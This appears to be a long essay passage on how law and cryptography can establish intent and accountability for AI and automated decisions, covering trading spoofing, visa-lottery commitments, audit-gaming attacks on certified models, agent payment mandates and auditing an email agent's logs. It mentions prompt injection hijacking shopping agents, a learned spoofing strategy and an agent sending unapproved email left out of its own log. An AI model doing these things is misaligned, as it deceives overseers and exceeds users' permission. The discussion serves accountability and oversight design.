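Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that legal tests of intent can rarely work for black-box AI systems. He divides the tests into three kinds. "Effect intent" is the intent to cause a prohibited result, as in market manipulation, and it is hard to prove if the operator could not predict what the system would do. "Basis intent" concerns the reasons for a decision, which may be impossible to find in an opaque network. "Gatekeeping intent" is intent that a claimant must prove before a legal protection applies, such as discriminatory intent in some constitutional cases.

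Suppose Coscia had asked Park for a network that learned by trial and error to make money, and it had learned to place large orders and cancel them. If neither man expected this, a prosecutor could not prove they intended it. Bathaee is right about that case, but he goes too far in claiming that little can be inferred about the people who create or deploy an opaque system. If Coscia had asked for a decoy and Park had rewarded the network for moving prices, the record of the training objective would have been nearly as damaging as the cancellation rules.

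A firm that saw its network cancel almost every large order in a test, and used it anyway, also could not easily claim ignorance. The *Quoine* majority considered knowledge up to the moment of the contract. That approach would be especially useful here, because developers may learn what their system does only after they have built it.

Bathaee rejects mandatory transparency because he thinks it would burden new companies and might be technically impossible for some systems. He also rejects strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they were not at fault. It is meant to encourage precautions, but he argues that people can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee. This seems too pessimistic, since a trading firm can limit the size of its network's orders without predicting any one of them. He prefers a sliding scale that keeps existing tests where people make the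 decisions with help from AI. Where a system acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits people had placed on it and how carefully they monitored it.

### Objective standards

If the law requires intent, a person might avoid liability by using a program that has none. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close this gap with objective standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which judge conduct without requiring proof of what anyone was thinking. They think the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use AI responsible.

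In the case of the network that learned to spoof, a court applying a duty of care would ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested for spoofing and prevented it. The firm's test plans and risk assessments would still be useful, as evidence of how careful it was rather than what it intended.

Such a standard works well for compensation but less well for crimes such as spoofing, because placing an order and later cancelling it is legal unless the trader intended to cancel from the start. Without an intent requirement, lawmakers would need another way to identify the bad orders, and a limit on cancellations, for instance, could also catch honest market makers. It would also be hard to justify a three-year prison sentence like Coscia's for careless testing alone.

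### Testing what changes a system's choice

Some researchers have tried to define intent so that it can apply to a machine. In 2018 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition based on what an agent would choose if it could not affect a certain outcome. Roughly, an agent chose an action in order to affect an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that other action led to the same outcome.

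Suppose a program earns $100 if its small order trades. This happens 30% of the time, or 80% if the program also places a large order on the other side. The large order has a 1% chance of trading, which would cost $1,000. The program's expected gain is therefore $30 without the large order and $70 with it ($80 minus $10), so it places the order. The definition can be applied by fixing one outcome at a time:

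| What is fixed | Expected gain with the large order | Expected gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 | $30 |
| The small order trades 80% of the time either way | $70 | $80 |
| The expected loss of $10 occurs either way | $70 | $20 |

In the second row, the program would do better without the large order, so by this definition it places that order to help the small one trade. In the third row, it would still place the large order, so its reason for placing that order isn't to trade it. One would expect this pattern from a spoofer.

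An honest trader might place a large order both to trade it and to improve the chances of trading a small one. If the large order has a 10% chance of trading and would gain him $1,000, his expected gain is $180 with it and $30 without it. Fixing the small order's chances at their level with the large order raises the second figure only to $80, and fixing the expected gain from the large order raises it only to $130. Fixing both raises it to $180, the same as with the large order. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition allows several outcomes to be fixed together, so it correctly counts both as intended.

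In 2024 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed this approach for machine-learning systems. They define intent for a policy (a rule for choosing actions in different situations) and allow an outcome to be guaranteed in only some of those situations. They also use the definition to infer the intentions of learning agents and language models from their behaviour. This is useful because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation requires the agent's beliefs and preferences, which an investigator may not know. An investigator could instead put the trading program in a simulated market where its small orders trade 80% of the time whether or not it places large ones, and see whether it stops placing them. The program would have to be able to detect the change or learn from it. Otherwise it might keep placing large orders even if their purpose was to help the small ones trade, and the investigator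 could miss that purpose.

Such a test might provide some of the information the court got from Coscia's cancellation rules. It could show what the program's choices depend on, even if nobody can read the network. But it could not show whether the firm wanted a spoofing program or got one by accident, so a criminal court would still need evidence about the people involved.

### Rulings and proposals since 2025

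Claimants can sometimes choose a claim that does not require proof of intent. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. Their claim was for disparate impact, so they did not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Neither decision established who was liable or helps much with offences such as spoofing that are defined by intent.

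Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular law. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate this question from whether the system is a legal person, so a court could attribute the system's conduct to a developer or user without giving the system any rights. A behavioural test like the one above could plausibly supply evidence of intent, though the court would still have to decide which person or company should answer for the conduct.

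O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. For an agent that trades futures, these laws would presumably include the ban on spoofing. Its developers would then need a working definition of the agent's intent, because they could not simply train it to avoid cancelling orders.

Another proposal concerns what developers should have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues against excusing a developer merely because an AI agent caused harm in a new or obscure way. The *Quoine* majority treated mistakes similarly, asking about the type of mistake without requiring Boonen to have predicted its details. It is hard to decide how broadly to define the type. The developer of almost any trading system could foresee that it may lose money, but might not be able to foresee that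 it may learn to spoof copper futures.

All these approaches need someone a court can hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people the law can find, question and replace. She argues that some AI agents may have no such identifiable person. In the two trading cases, Park could explain what Coscia had asked for, and Boonen could explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin.

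## Proving that the committed decision rule was the one applied

In the trading cases, nobody disputed which program had placed the orders, and the courts could hear how it worked. People affected by an automated government decision often have to trust the agency about both. They can't confirm that the agency used the program it described, or that it didn't rerun the program until it got the answer it wanted. Cryptographers have worked out how an agency could prove both without publishing the program or anyone's data. One of their main examples is a US visa lottery that went wrong.

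### The visa lottery of 2011

Each year the US State Department distributes 50,000 immigrant visas by lottery to people from countries that have historically sent few immigrants. It draws 100,000 winners, who may then apply for a visa. For the 2012 programme it received almost 15 million petitions in the 30 days from 5 October 2010. It posted the results on 1 May 2011 and took them down four days later, after complaints that almost all the winners had entered on the first two days. By then about 22,000 winners had seen that they had won, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), and nearly 2 million applicants had visited the results page, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today*. On 13 May the department declared the draw invalid.

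Federal regulations require the department to hold the lottery in three steps. A computer numbers the petitions in each region, roughly in order of arrival. It then puts them in random order, and the department takes as many as it needs from the top. In 2011 the program for the second step did not change the order. It selected petitions in the order they were stored on the hard drives, so 98% of the winners had entered on 5 or 6 October. The other 2% had entered later, but the storage software had placed their petitions in gaps left by the initial rush.

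The State Department had used a commercial statistics program successfully for years. Its Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) reports that in November 2010 the department's technology office decided to replace the program and asked a contractor to write a new one. The testers checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A draw with no randomness passes both tests. Meanwhile, the contractor responsible for the old program was still preparing to run it.

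Some of the winners sued to keep their places. A judge dismissed the case on 14 July 2011, and the next day the department published the results of a new draw, in which most of the plaintiffs had lost. The appeals court agreed that the first draw was unlawful because it was not random. It also found that the department had been negligent at most.

### Why entrants could not check the draw

Entrants noticed the error only because it left an obvious pattern in the dates. If the program had shuffled the petitions properly and then moved a few favoured names to the top, entrants would probably have seen nothing odd.

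Publishing the program would not have solved this, according to Kroll and colleagues' *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The lottery software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners. A full check would also need the list of entrants, many of whom want to keep their applications secret. Some winners risk reprisals at home from people who believe the US government chose them as secret collaborators. The department could publish numbers instead of names, but an official could then decide after the draw which people had the winning numbers.

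An official could also rig the result of a perfectly random program by running it until favoured entrants won and publishing only that draw, just as the adviser with 1,024 envelopes opened only the one that fitted. If 100,000 of 15 million entrants win, and we ignore the regional limits, a favoured entrant has a 1 in 150 chance in each draw. The official would need about 150 draws, on average, for that person to win, and about 3.4 million for three favoured people to win in the same draw. A computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

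### Three commitments and a proof

Kroll and colleagues propose that an agency publish a cryptographic commitment to its program long before it makes any decisions. When it decides a case, it also commits to the applicant's data and to the result. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the checker) that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, but a dishonest prover has almost no chance of passing off a false one.

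Suppose a city tops up low incomes to $1,100 a month, so each payment equals $1,100 minus the applicant's monthly income. The city wants the public to be able to check that it treats everyone alike, but it will not publish the guaranteed level or anyone's income or payment.

To commit to an amount, measured in hundreds of dollars, the city picks a random number, calculates 4^amount × 9^random number, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 47. On 1 March it commits to the level, 11, with the random number 12, which gives a remainder of 25. Rosa then applies with an income of $700 and Tom with an income of $900.

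| | Secret amount | Secret random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed level | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| Rosa's income | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Rosa's payment | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Tom's income | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Tom's payment | 2 | 9 | 2 |

For each applicant, the city chooses two random numbers that add up to 12. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product of an applicant's two commitments must leave the same remainder when divided by 47 as the commitment to the level, which is 25. Anyone can check that it does, since 6 × 12 for Rosa and 36 × 2 for Tom both equal 72, which leaves 25. The public now knows that both decisions used the level fixed on 1 March, but not what that level is, because any amount could produce 25 with a suitable random number. The city privately gives Rosa the amounts and random numbers behind her two commitments so that she can confirm it used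 her real income.

### Switching the rule afterwards

In April the city runs short of money. An official decides to treat Rosa as if the level had been $1,000 and pays her $300. With the same random number as before, the commitment to her payment is now 3, and 6 × 3 is 18, not 25.

The official could publish a new commitment to a level of $1,000, which also comes to 18, and Rosa's figures would then match it. But everyone can see that the city published 25 on 1 March, and Tom's payment still matches 25. He could also look for a random number that makes a payment of $300 fit the old commitment of 12. With numbers this small he would find one, since 4^3 × 9^1 leaves 12 too. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with them.

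The official would do better to leave the rule alone and change the data. If he records Rosa's income as $800, the commitment to it is 24. The commitment to a $300 payment is 3, and 24 × 3 is 72, which again leaves 25. The proof is valid although the input is false. Rosa can catch him because she knows what she earns and can ask him to open the commitment to her income. But if Rosa had lied about her income, the city's figures would still agree.

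Real decision rules contain conditions and comparisons, which a single multiplication can't check. With a general-purpose proof system, an agency can translate a whole program into arithmetic and prove all of it together. It can also prove that it knows what its commitments contain. Without such a proof, an agency could publish a meaningless number as a commitment and later refuse to open it. A court could then infer that the missing contents were unfavorable to the agency, as it may when a party destroys evidence, but it wouldn't know what the agency had done.

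### Choosing the random numbers fairly

For a lottery, the proof must also cover the random numbers. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the agency calculate all of them from one short starting value, called a seed. A computer that starts from the same seed always produces the same winners, so an auditor can repeat the draw.

The State Department must not be able to choose a seed for the winners it would produce. One proposed solution combines three values: a random value that the department commits to before anyone enters, a value drawn in public or supplied by independent organisations, and a value unique to each entry, such as a hash of the application. The department can't choose a convenient seed because it fixes its own value before it learns the public one, and outsiders can't predict the winners because they don't know the department's value.

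Drawing a random seed can still go wrong in practice. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs lottery games for several US states, installed software on the computer that controlled a draw and used the software to buy winning tickets. The 1969 US draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, turned out to favour some months, though nobody is known to have tampered with it. An agency that decides cases one at a time can also place a favoured person where they will receive a lucky number, so it may have to commit to the order of the cases before anyone draws the seed.

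### A faithfully applied rule can still be a bad one

The scheme would not necessarily have prevented the failure of 2011. If the State Department had committed to its faulty program, it could have given everyone a valid proof that it had applied that program to every petition, even though the program did not shuffle anything. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check that the committed code carries out the law. That body would have to test the code more thoroughly than the department's contractor tested the faulty program.

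The early deadline might have helped more than the proof. The department decided to write a new program in November 2010, around the time the entry period ended. Having to commit to its software before accepting entries would have forced it to use the old program or finish the new one earlier. The deadline also makes it harder to write a rule that targets particular people, although an official who can guess what someone's application will contain could still try.

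As well as omitting real petitions, an official could add petitions from people who do not exist and, if a fake petition won, give the place to a friend. The proof would still be valid, because the program would have treated the fake petition like any other. Voting researchers have methods for detecting extra ballots, but Kroll and colleagues describe detecting fake lottery entries as technically difficult.

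Applying one rule to everyone does not make the rule fair. The city could flawlessly apply a guaranteed level that is too low for anyone to live on. An agency can prove some facts about the content of a rule, for example that each decision would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. But the rule could pass that test while relying on a factor such as working hours, which may differ between men and women. Cryptography can't determine which kind of fairness matters, so someone must decide that first.

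The proof links the record to the result mathematically, so it is strong evidence of what caused a decision, unlike a hedge document or an allocation statement. But Rosa's proof does not show why the city chose $1,100, and an official could have picked the figure to exclude a particular group.

### The applicant who lies about what she sent

Kroll described an early version of this scheme in his 2015 doctoral thesis. He informally analysed how to hold the authority to account if it cheated, but not what would happen if an applicant lied. In *Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2018) set out a general method for deciding who is to blame when a protocol fails, and found that any applicant could falsely accuse the authority.

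Suppose Rosa reports an income of $700 and receives $400. She then complains that she reported $500 and should have received $600. The city can open its commitment to show that it used $700, but the city made that commitment itself, so a judge can't tell whether Rosa is lying or the city changed her figure before committing to it. If anyone can make an accusation that nobody can refute, the evidence can't distinguish honest agencies from dishonest ones.

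Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) fixed this flaw in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* by making the applicant commit to her own data and sign the commitment. The authority checks the commitment and enters it in a public append-only log together with its zero-knowledge proof, then signs the result it sends back. If Rosa later claims that she reported $500, anyone can see that the commitment she signed does not open to that figure. If the city changes her $700 to $800, its own commitment will not match hers.

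The researchers wrote a procedure for judging such disputes and had a computer check that it always blames the right party. They count a person or group as responsible if their misbehaviour would have been enough by itself to cause the failure, and no smaller group's would have been. If two people must combine their halves of a key to leak a secret, they are responsible only as a pair. The judge can be a newspaper or any member of the public, because the procedure needs only the log, the complaint and a way to find out whether the result was correct. The judge can also blame both sides. If the city posts an invalid proof and Rosa files a claim over a wrong payment anyway, she has broken the rules too, since an honest applicant would have checked the log first.

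The computer took about two hours to verify this repair and half an hour to verify an alternative in which the applicant supplies the commitment to her data that the authority uses in its proof. Both checks verify the design, so an agency would not have to repeat them for each decision.

The repaired scheme still has gaps. A judge who wants to know whether the city's result was right needs a reliable source that can check it against the secret rule, and a newspaper would not normally have one. The city can also stall by posting an invalid proof, at which point an honest applicant stops. Künnemann and colleagues had to leave random choices out of their model, so their verification covers the city's payments but not lotteries such as the visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues used as their example.

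### Keeping a certified model from being swapped

People sometimes replace an approved program with an unapproved one. For example, many US jurisdictions allow officials to use voting software only after testers have certified it, but in many cases officials have installed updated versions that nobody had certified.

Companies that use machine learning could do the same less visibly. Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. After an auditor tests the model and finds it accurate, the insurer replaces it with one that denies more claims and saves money. To prevent this "model switching", the insurer can commit to the model during the audit, and the auditor can sign the commitment. With each later decision, the insurer sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model made that decision. This is the same scheme as the city's, with a trained model in place of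 the guaranteed level.

An oversight body can judge the city's rule by reading it and comparing it with the law. The insurer, however, usually wants to keep its model secret even from the auditor, who might learn little from reading millions of numbers anyway. The auditor therefore tests the model on past claims whose correct outcomes are known. The insurer proves in zero knowledge how many the model got right, so the certificate is only as reliable as the test.

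### Commit first, then test

Suppose the auditor has 20 test claims and requires the insurer's model to get all of them right. A model that is right on only 30% of ordinary claims would pass by luck with probability 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion. A good model that is right on 99% would pass with probability of about 0.82. If the insurer commits to its model before the auditor picks the claims at random, a pass gives a likelihood ratio of about 23 billion in favour of the good model.

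If the insurer sees the 20 claims before it commits to a model, it can build one that gives the right answers to those claims and denies every other claim. This model is certain to pass without anyone breaking the commitment or the proof, so passing is no longer evidence that a model is good. Adding more test claims does not help if the insurer sees them all before it commits.

Luck and colleagues showed how to carry out this attack even when the auditor also demands proof that the company trained its model properly. Their main example is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of tests, such as whether a claim exceeds a certain amount. The company takes each audit record with its correct answer and adds two invented records for each feature, both marked "deny". These match the audit record except that one has a slightly higher value for that feature and the other a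 slightly lower value. For 1,000 audit records with 20 features each, the company would add 40,000 false records. It then trains the tree by the standard method until the records at the end of each branch all have the same answer.

The resulting tree answers every audit record correctly, and the researchers prove that it approves a new claim only if the claim is almost identical to an audit record. The company can prove that it followed the training procedure, because the fault is entirely in the data.

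In experiments, the attack produced the gap described earlier, between over 99% and under 30% accuracy. It also worked on other types of model, and even when the company had seen only a small fraction of the audit data. The company can also evade an auditor who statistically compares its training data with the audit data, by adding extra copies of the audit records until the averages agree closely enough to pass a standard test.

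A similar trick defeats tests of fairness. One common measure compares the approval rates of two groups, such as men and women. The company trains its model to answer at random on the audit records, so that both groups have about the same approval rate there, and to decide by sex alone on other records. The auditor finds almost no difference between the groups, though outside the audit records the model approves nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other.

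The researchers' third attack targets privacy certificates and does not need the audit data. A company can protect the people in its training set by adding enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record. If the company secretly includes many copies of one person's record, the noise is too small to hide that person. Committing before the audit would not by itself stop this, because the company gains nothing from knowing how the auditor will test the model.

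The researchers found six schemes at least partly open to such attacks. In three of them, the weakness depends on the auditor using public data, as the designers apparently intended. Two of the three schemes that resisted require checks to continue while the model is in use. The researchers do not claim that the cryptography in any of the schemes is faulty.

For tests of accuracy and fairness, the auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the test data after the company has committed, but this is expensive because each audit needs new data. If the company learns much of the test data during one audit, the auditor can't safely reuse the data in the next. Auditors now typically disclose the test data to the company, and nothing forces the company to finish its model beforehand. Even fresh data protect customers only while new claims resemble the ones the auditor used. A model that was accurate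 on last year's claims may do badly after a flood, even if the company committed to it before the audit.

### The cost of a proof

A commitment takes very little computation, and it is typically no larger than a few hundred bytes, however large the program. The proofs take much more computation, and the amount depends on the size of the model. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues reported that they could prove the accuracy of a 1,029-node decision tree on 5,000 test records in 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per record. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed an input correctly. Newer systems may be faster.

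Proving times of this order hardly matter for a benefits office with a simple rule. An insurer that used the larger model for 10,000 claims a day would need more than 100 machines like the one in the 2024 test, running day and night, to prove every decision. If the model is already public, the insurer can avoid some of this work because the proof doesn't have to hide anything.

The insurer could also commit to all its decisions and prove only a sample. If it had used a different model for 1% of its claims and the auditor chose 300 claims at random, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one decided by the different model. The insurer must make its commitments before it learns which claims the auditor will choose. Otherwise it could run the certified model on those 300 and any other model on the rest.

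## Recording a person's permission before an AI agent acts

An agency can commit to a decision rule that has already been written, but a person who asks an AI agent to buy shoes has usually only described what she wants in a few lines of chat. If the agent buys the wrong pair, she may disagree with the shop and her bank about what she allowed. Payment companies are therefore developing authorisation records that the user signs before the agent pays, so that everyone can check the purchase against the same document.

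### What the user signs

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). At the same time, Google published version 0.2, which added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 and includes a sample purchase.

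Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves two signed documents called mandates. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy. The card network, the merchant's payment processor and the company that supplies the card details receive the Payment Mandate, which sets out what the agent may pay.

If the user is present, she approves the purchase after the agent has made all its choices. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a list of the basket's contents and prices. A separate screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, then shows her the basket and the payment. When she approves them, for example with a fingerprint, the screen creates the signed mandates. Both contain the hash of the merchant's list, so nobody can later attach the payment to a different basket.

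If the user will be away, she signs "open" mandates that set limits. Version 0.2 includes limits on merchants, items, the amount, the payment date and the total of repeated payments. For example, she might accept either of two styles of shoe plus one particular pair of socks. The agent can then choose the style and, if she has allowed several merchants, the merchant. After filling a basket, the agent signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. Her open mandates name this key, so another program can't use them. The merchant checks the basket against her limits on merchants and items, and the payment companies check the payment against her limits on money. A merchant who is unsure can refuse and have her approve the final basket herself.

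The agent also drafts the mandates. It has to infer what the user wants from the conversation, and AP2 doesn't specify how. The user can correct mistakes at the approval screen if she reads it.

AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf, if the merchant and the payment companies trust that company. This spares the user from managing a key, but the evidence of her approval then comes from a company that may be partly to blame for a bad purchase. If she denies approving the purchase, the company's signature can't prove that she did. The city had the same problem when it committed to Rosa's income by itself.

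### Gold shoes for Saturday

Suppose Maya needs gold trainers for a wedding on Saturday. On Monday she asks her agent to buy the SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold in a women's size 9, for no more than $200, and to make sure the shoes arrive in time. She signs open mandates that are valid for an hour and goes to work. The agent buys the shoes for $199 with standard shipping, and they arrive the following Tuesday. (The shoe, the prices and the shipping terms come from a sample purchase in AP2's documentation. Maya and the wedding are invented.)

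| | Maya's mandates | The purchase | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair, identified by product code | Same code | Passes |
| Shop | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Passes |
| Price | Up to $200 | $199 | Passes |
| Delivery | No entry | Standard shipping | Nobody checks |

An auditor who compared the mandates with the receipts would find no discrepancy. Maya's deadline is missing because version 0.2 has no standard limit for delivery dates; its date limit applies only to the payment. Developers may define new kinds of limit, and a delivery limit would have required the merchant to reject the order. But the agent would still have needed to realise that the deadline mattered and put it in the mandate, and nobody can list in advance everything that would make a purchase useless to her.

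Maya's complaint might also be false. A buyer who stopped wanting the shoes on Wednesday could make up a wedding. She would have signed the same mandates on Monday, so the mandates are no evidence either way about the deadline. The chat with the agent would be much better evidence, if someone had kept it and could show that nobody had edited it since.

A mandate can also misstate what the person wants. The merchant matches items by product code and ignores their names. In the sample purchase, the code includes the shoe size but the title in the open mandate doesn't. If the agent picked the code for a size 8 and the screen showed only the title, Maya could approve the wrong size without noticing, and the purchase would pass every later check.

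The mandates in AP2 are meant to limit the damage from an agent's bad choices, in Maya's case to $200. AP2's designers don't claim to prevent such choices. They assume that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as a product page, contains instructions that take over its behaviour. A manipulated agent might still buy a poor product at the highest permitted price.

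Even that limit requires someone to count the purchases. If Maya had allowed two shops, a manipulated agent could try to buy a pair from each, and each shop would see a valid order for one pair. The rules forbid the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt has been rejected, but this restrains only an agent whose software works properly. The card network might see both payments, and version 0.2 allows it to refuse the second but doesn't require it to.

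### Mandates in a dispute

If Maya tells her bank that she never agreed to the purchase, the bank can look at the Payment Mandate, which shows the amount and the payee but not the items. To see the items, it needs the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the agent. Whoever investigates must verify both mandates, recompute the hash of the merchant's signed list and check that the receipts refer to the same two mandates. Under AP2's rules, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw only after these checks.

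This evidence would be strong against a merchant who had changed the basket after Maya signed. It would also be strong against Maya if she claimed to have set a limit of $150, as long as her own key had signed the mandate. On her complaint about the late delivery, it shows only that she hadn't made the date a condition. If she had been present and approved a basket marked "standard shipping", the merchant would have a better answer, though she might still have tapped the button without reading.

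AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long anyone must keep the mandates or how the bank obtains the Checkout Mandate, which it lacks. Its designers say an automatic way to request that mandate would be very useful but leave it to a later version. For now, the bank may depend on the merchant to provide it, and the merchant stands to lose money if the complaint succeeds.

### Verifiable Intent

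Mastercard developed a compatible format, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), with Google and also contributed it to FIDO. In April 2026 it was a draft, version 0.1. It links three layers of signed records. The first connects the user to a key on her device and lasts about a year. In the second, she either approves a final basket, which gives the agent about 15 minutes to complete the purchase, or sets limits that last between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent acts alone, the third layer records its final choices and is valid for about five minutes.

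A 30-day mandate is convenient if Maya is waiting for a price to fall, but it is weaker evidence of what she wants on the last day, because she might have bought other shoes by then. An executive's old trading plan may also no longer match what the executive wants, but in that case the law favors the older decision.

Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant. According to Mastercard, the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. A customer who asked for a red racket and received a blue one could point to a signed record of the request, but the record would not have stopped the purchase. Despite its name, the format is designed to prove that the agent stayed within the user's permission. It does not cover dispute resolution either.

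Banks and shops also need a way to send this information with a card payment, which they don't routinely do today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

### A confirmation without a grant

The merchant and the payment companies check a mandate before any money moves. When an agent sends an email, there may be no outside check, and the agent's own log may be the only record that someone approved it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an example of this kind, using records that Zhao constructed for teaching without running an agent.

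A firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in a folder and email them to people, and states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test this statement because it doesn't give a period or explain what counts as approval. Zhao replaces it with the claim that, in March 2026, every email that the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. That version requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission issued by a separate program, the authorisation server, and the policy requires it to name the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

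The new claim is testable but narrower. For example, the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without breaching P-7.

The agent, the authorisation server and the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each keep a log. The three logs are consistent for the email labelled tx-19. The server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that the user "alvarez" had approved a grant for that recipient and attachment. The agent's log lists the same grant, and the gateway recorded at 10:02:15 that it had delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same address.

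Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to press@example.net. The agent's log shows that "alvarez" confirmed the email in the chat window but lists no grant, and the server has no grant that covers the email. The agent's log lists no grant for tx-31 either, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
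| tx-19 | Names a grant | Matching grant, approved before sending | Meets P-7 |
| tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat window | Complete, no matching grant | Violates P-7 |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost | Undecidable |

The confirmation of tx-23 is weaker than a grant because the agent's own software wrote it. If that software were faulty or manipulated, it could log a confirmation that nobody gave. Zhao quotes a draft standard for AI agent identity that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group published in September 2026. Under the draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

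Alvarez may well have wanted to send tx-23. The finding establishes only that the firm broke its own policy, not who is legally responsible. The grant for tx-19 is similarly limited because the server would have recorded the same approval whether Alvarez had read the attachment or clicked without looking. Neither a grant nor a confirmation records why the agent acted, and some designers want the agent to declare its reason separately.

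### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The claim about March is contradicted if the records establish that even one email violated P-7. It is supported if there is evidence that the auditor has seen every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Here tx-23 alone contradicts the claim, however many other emails complied. This holds only if the server's log is complete, because the grant might have been in a missing part. Even without tx-23, the claim wouldn't be supported, because the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant, and no one can find a grant for tx-31.

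Zhao wants the firm and the auditor to agree on the policy, the period, the records and the rule for reaching a verdict before anyone looks at the logs. Otherwise the firm could look at tx-23 and argue that it had always meant a chat confirmation to count as approval. General Electric made a similar argument when it told its auditors that the boundaries in its hedge documents had only been illustrative.

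Calling tx-31 undecidable is fair to a firm that lost its log by accident, but it could reward a firm that loses logs on purpose. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle the question. A customer could settle this by contract, for instance by treating any email without a surviving grant as unapproved. The firm would then have a reason to protect its logs, but it would sometimes be blamed for emails that someone had approved.

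### Two histories with the same log

Zhao gives three conditions for supporting such a claim about an agent. The auditor needs evidence that would reveal any violation the agent didn't record, such as a log that the agent doesn't write. If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that approval and the details that matter, such as the recipient. The auditor must also test separately whether the log is complete and whether anyone has altered it.

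The proof that these conditions are necessary compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs them. In the second, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

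The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because it includes *c*. If it shows that the agent sent *c*, and a complete grant log contains no matching grant, the two logs contradict the claim.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's software records that Alvarez approved an email, its log could look the same if Alvarez had done nothing. An independent record that omits the recipient is also ambiguous, because permission to "send email" could refer to a message to the firm's lawyer or one to a newspaper. The draft standard on agent identity requires seven fields in every audit log, and Zhao points out that they include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

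The proof assumes that the gateway and the server are accurate and that the team running the agent can't alter those systems' logs. In the example, other teams at the same firm run both systems. This protects the auditor from a faulty agent or a dishonest team, but not from a firm whose teams cooperate to deceive him. To guard against that, he would want a record from outside the firm, such as the recipient's copy of the email. The proof also assumes that whoever is signed in as "alvarez" is Alvarez.

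It also concerns certainty, whereas auditors usually work with samples and accept a small risk of error. If an agent's log had matched the gateway's for thousands of emails, an auditor might reasonably trust the agent's log for an hour when the gateway's was down. That would mean relying on the agent's past behaviour, which is risky if someone may have manipulated the agent since.

### A valid log with an email missing

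Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what their agents did. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, meaning each entry contains the hash of the one before. Every signature and hash is correct, but the log lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four.

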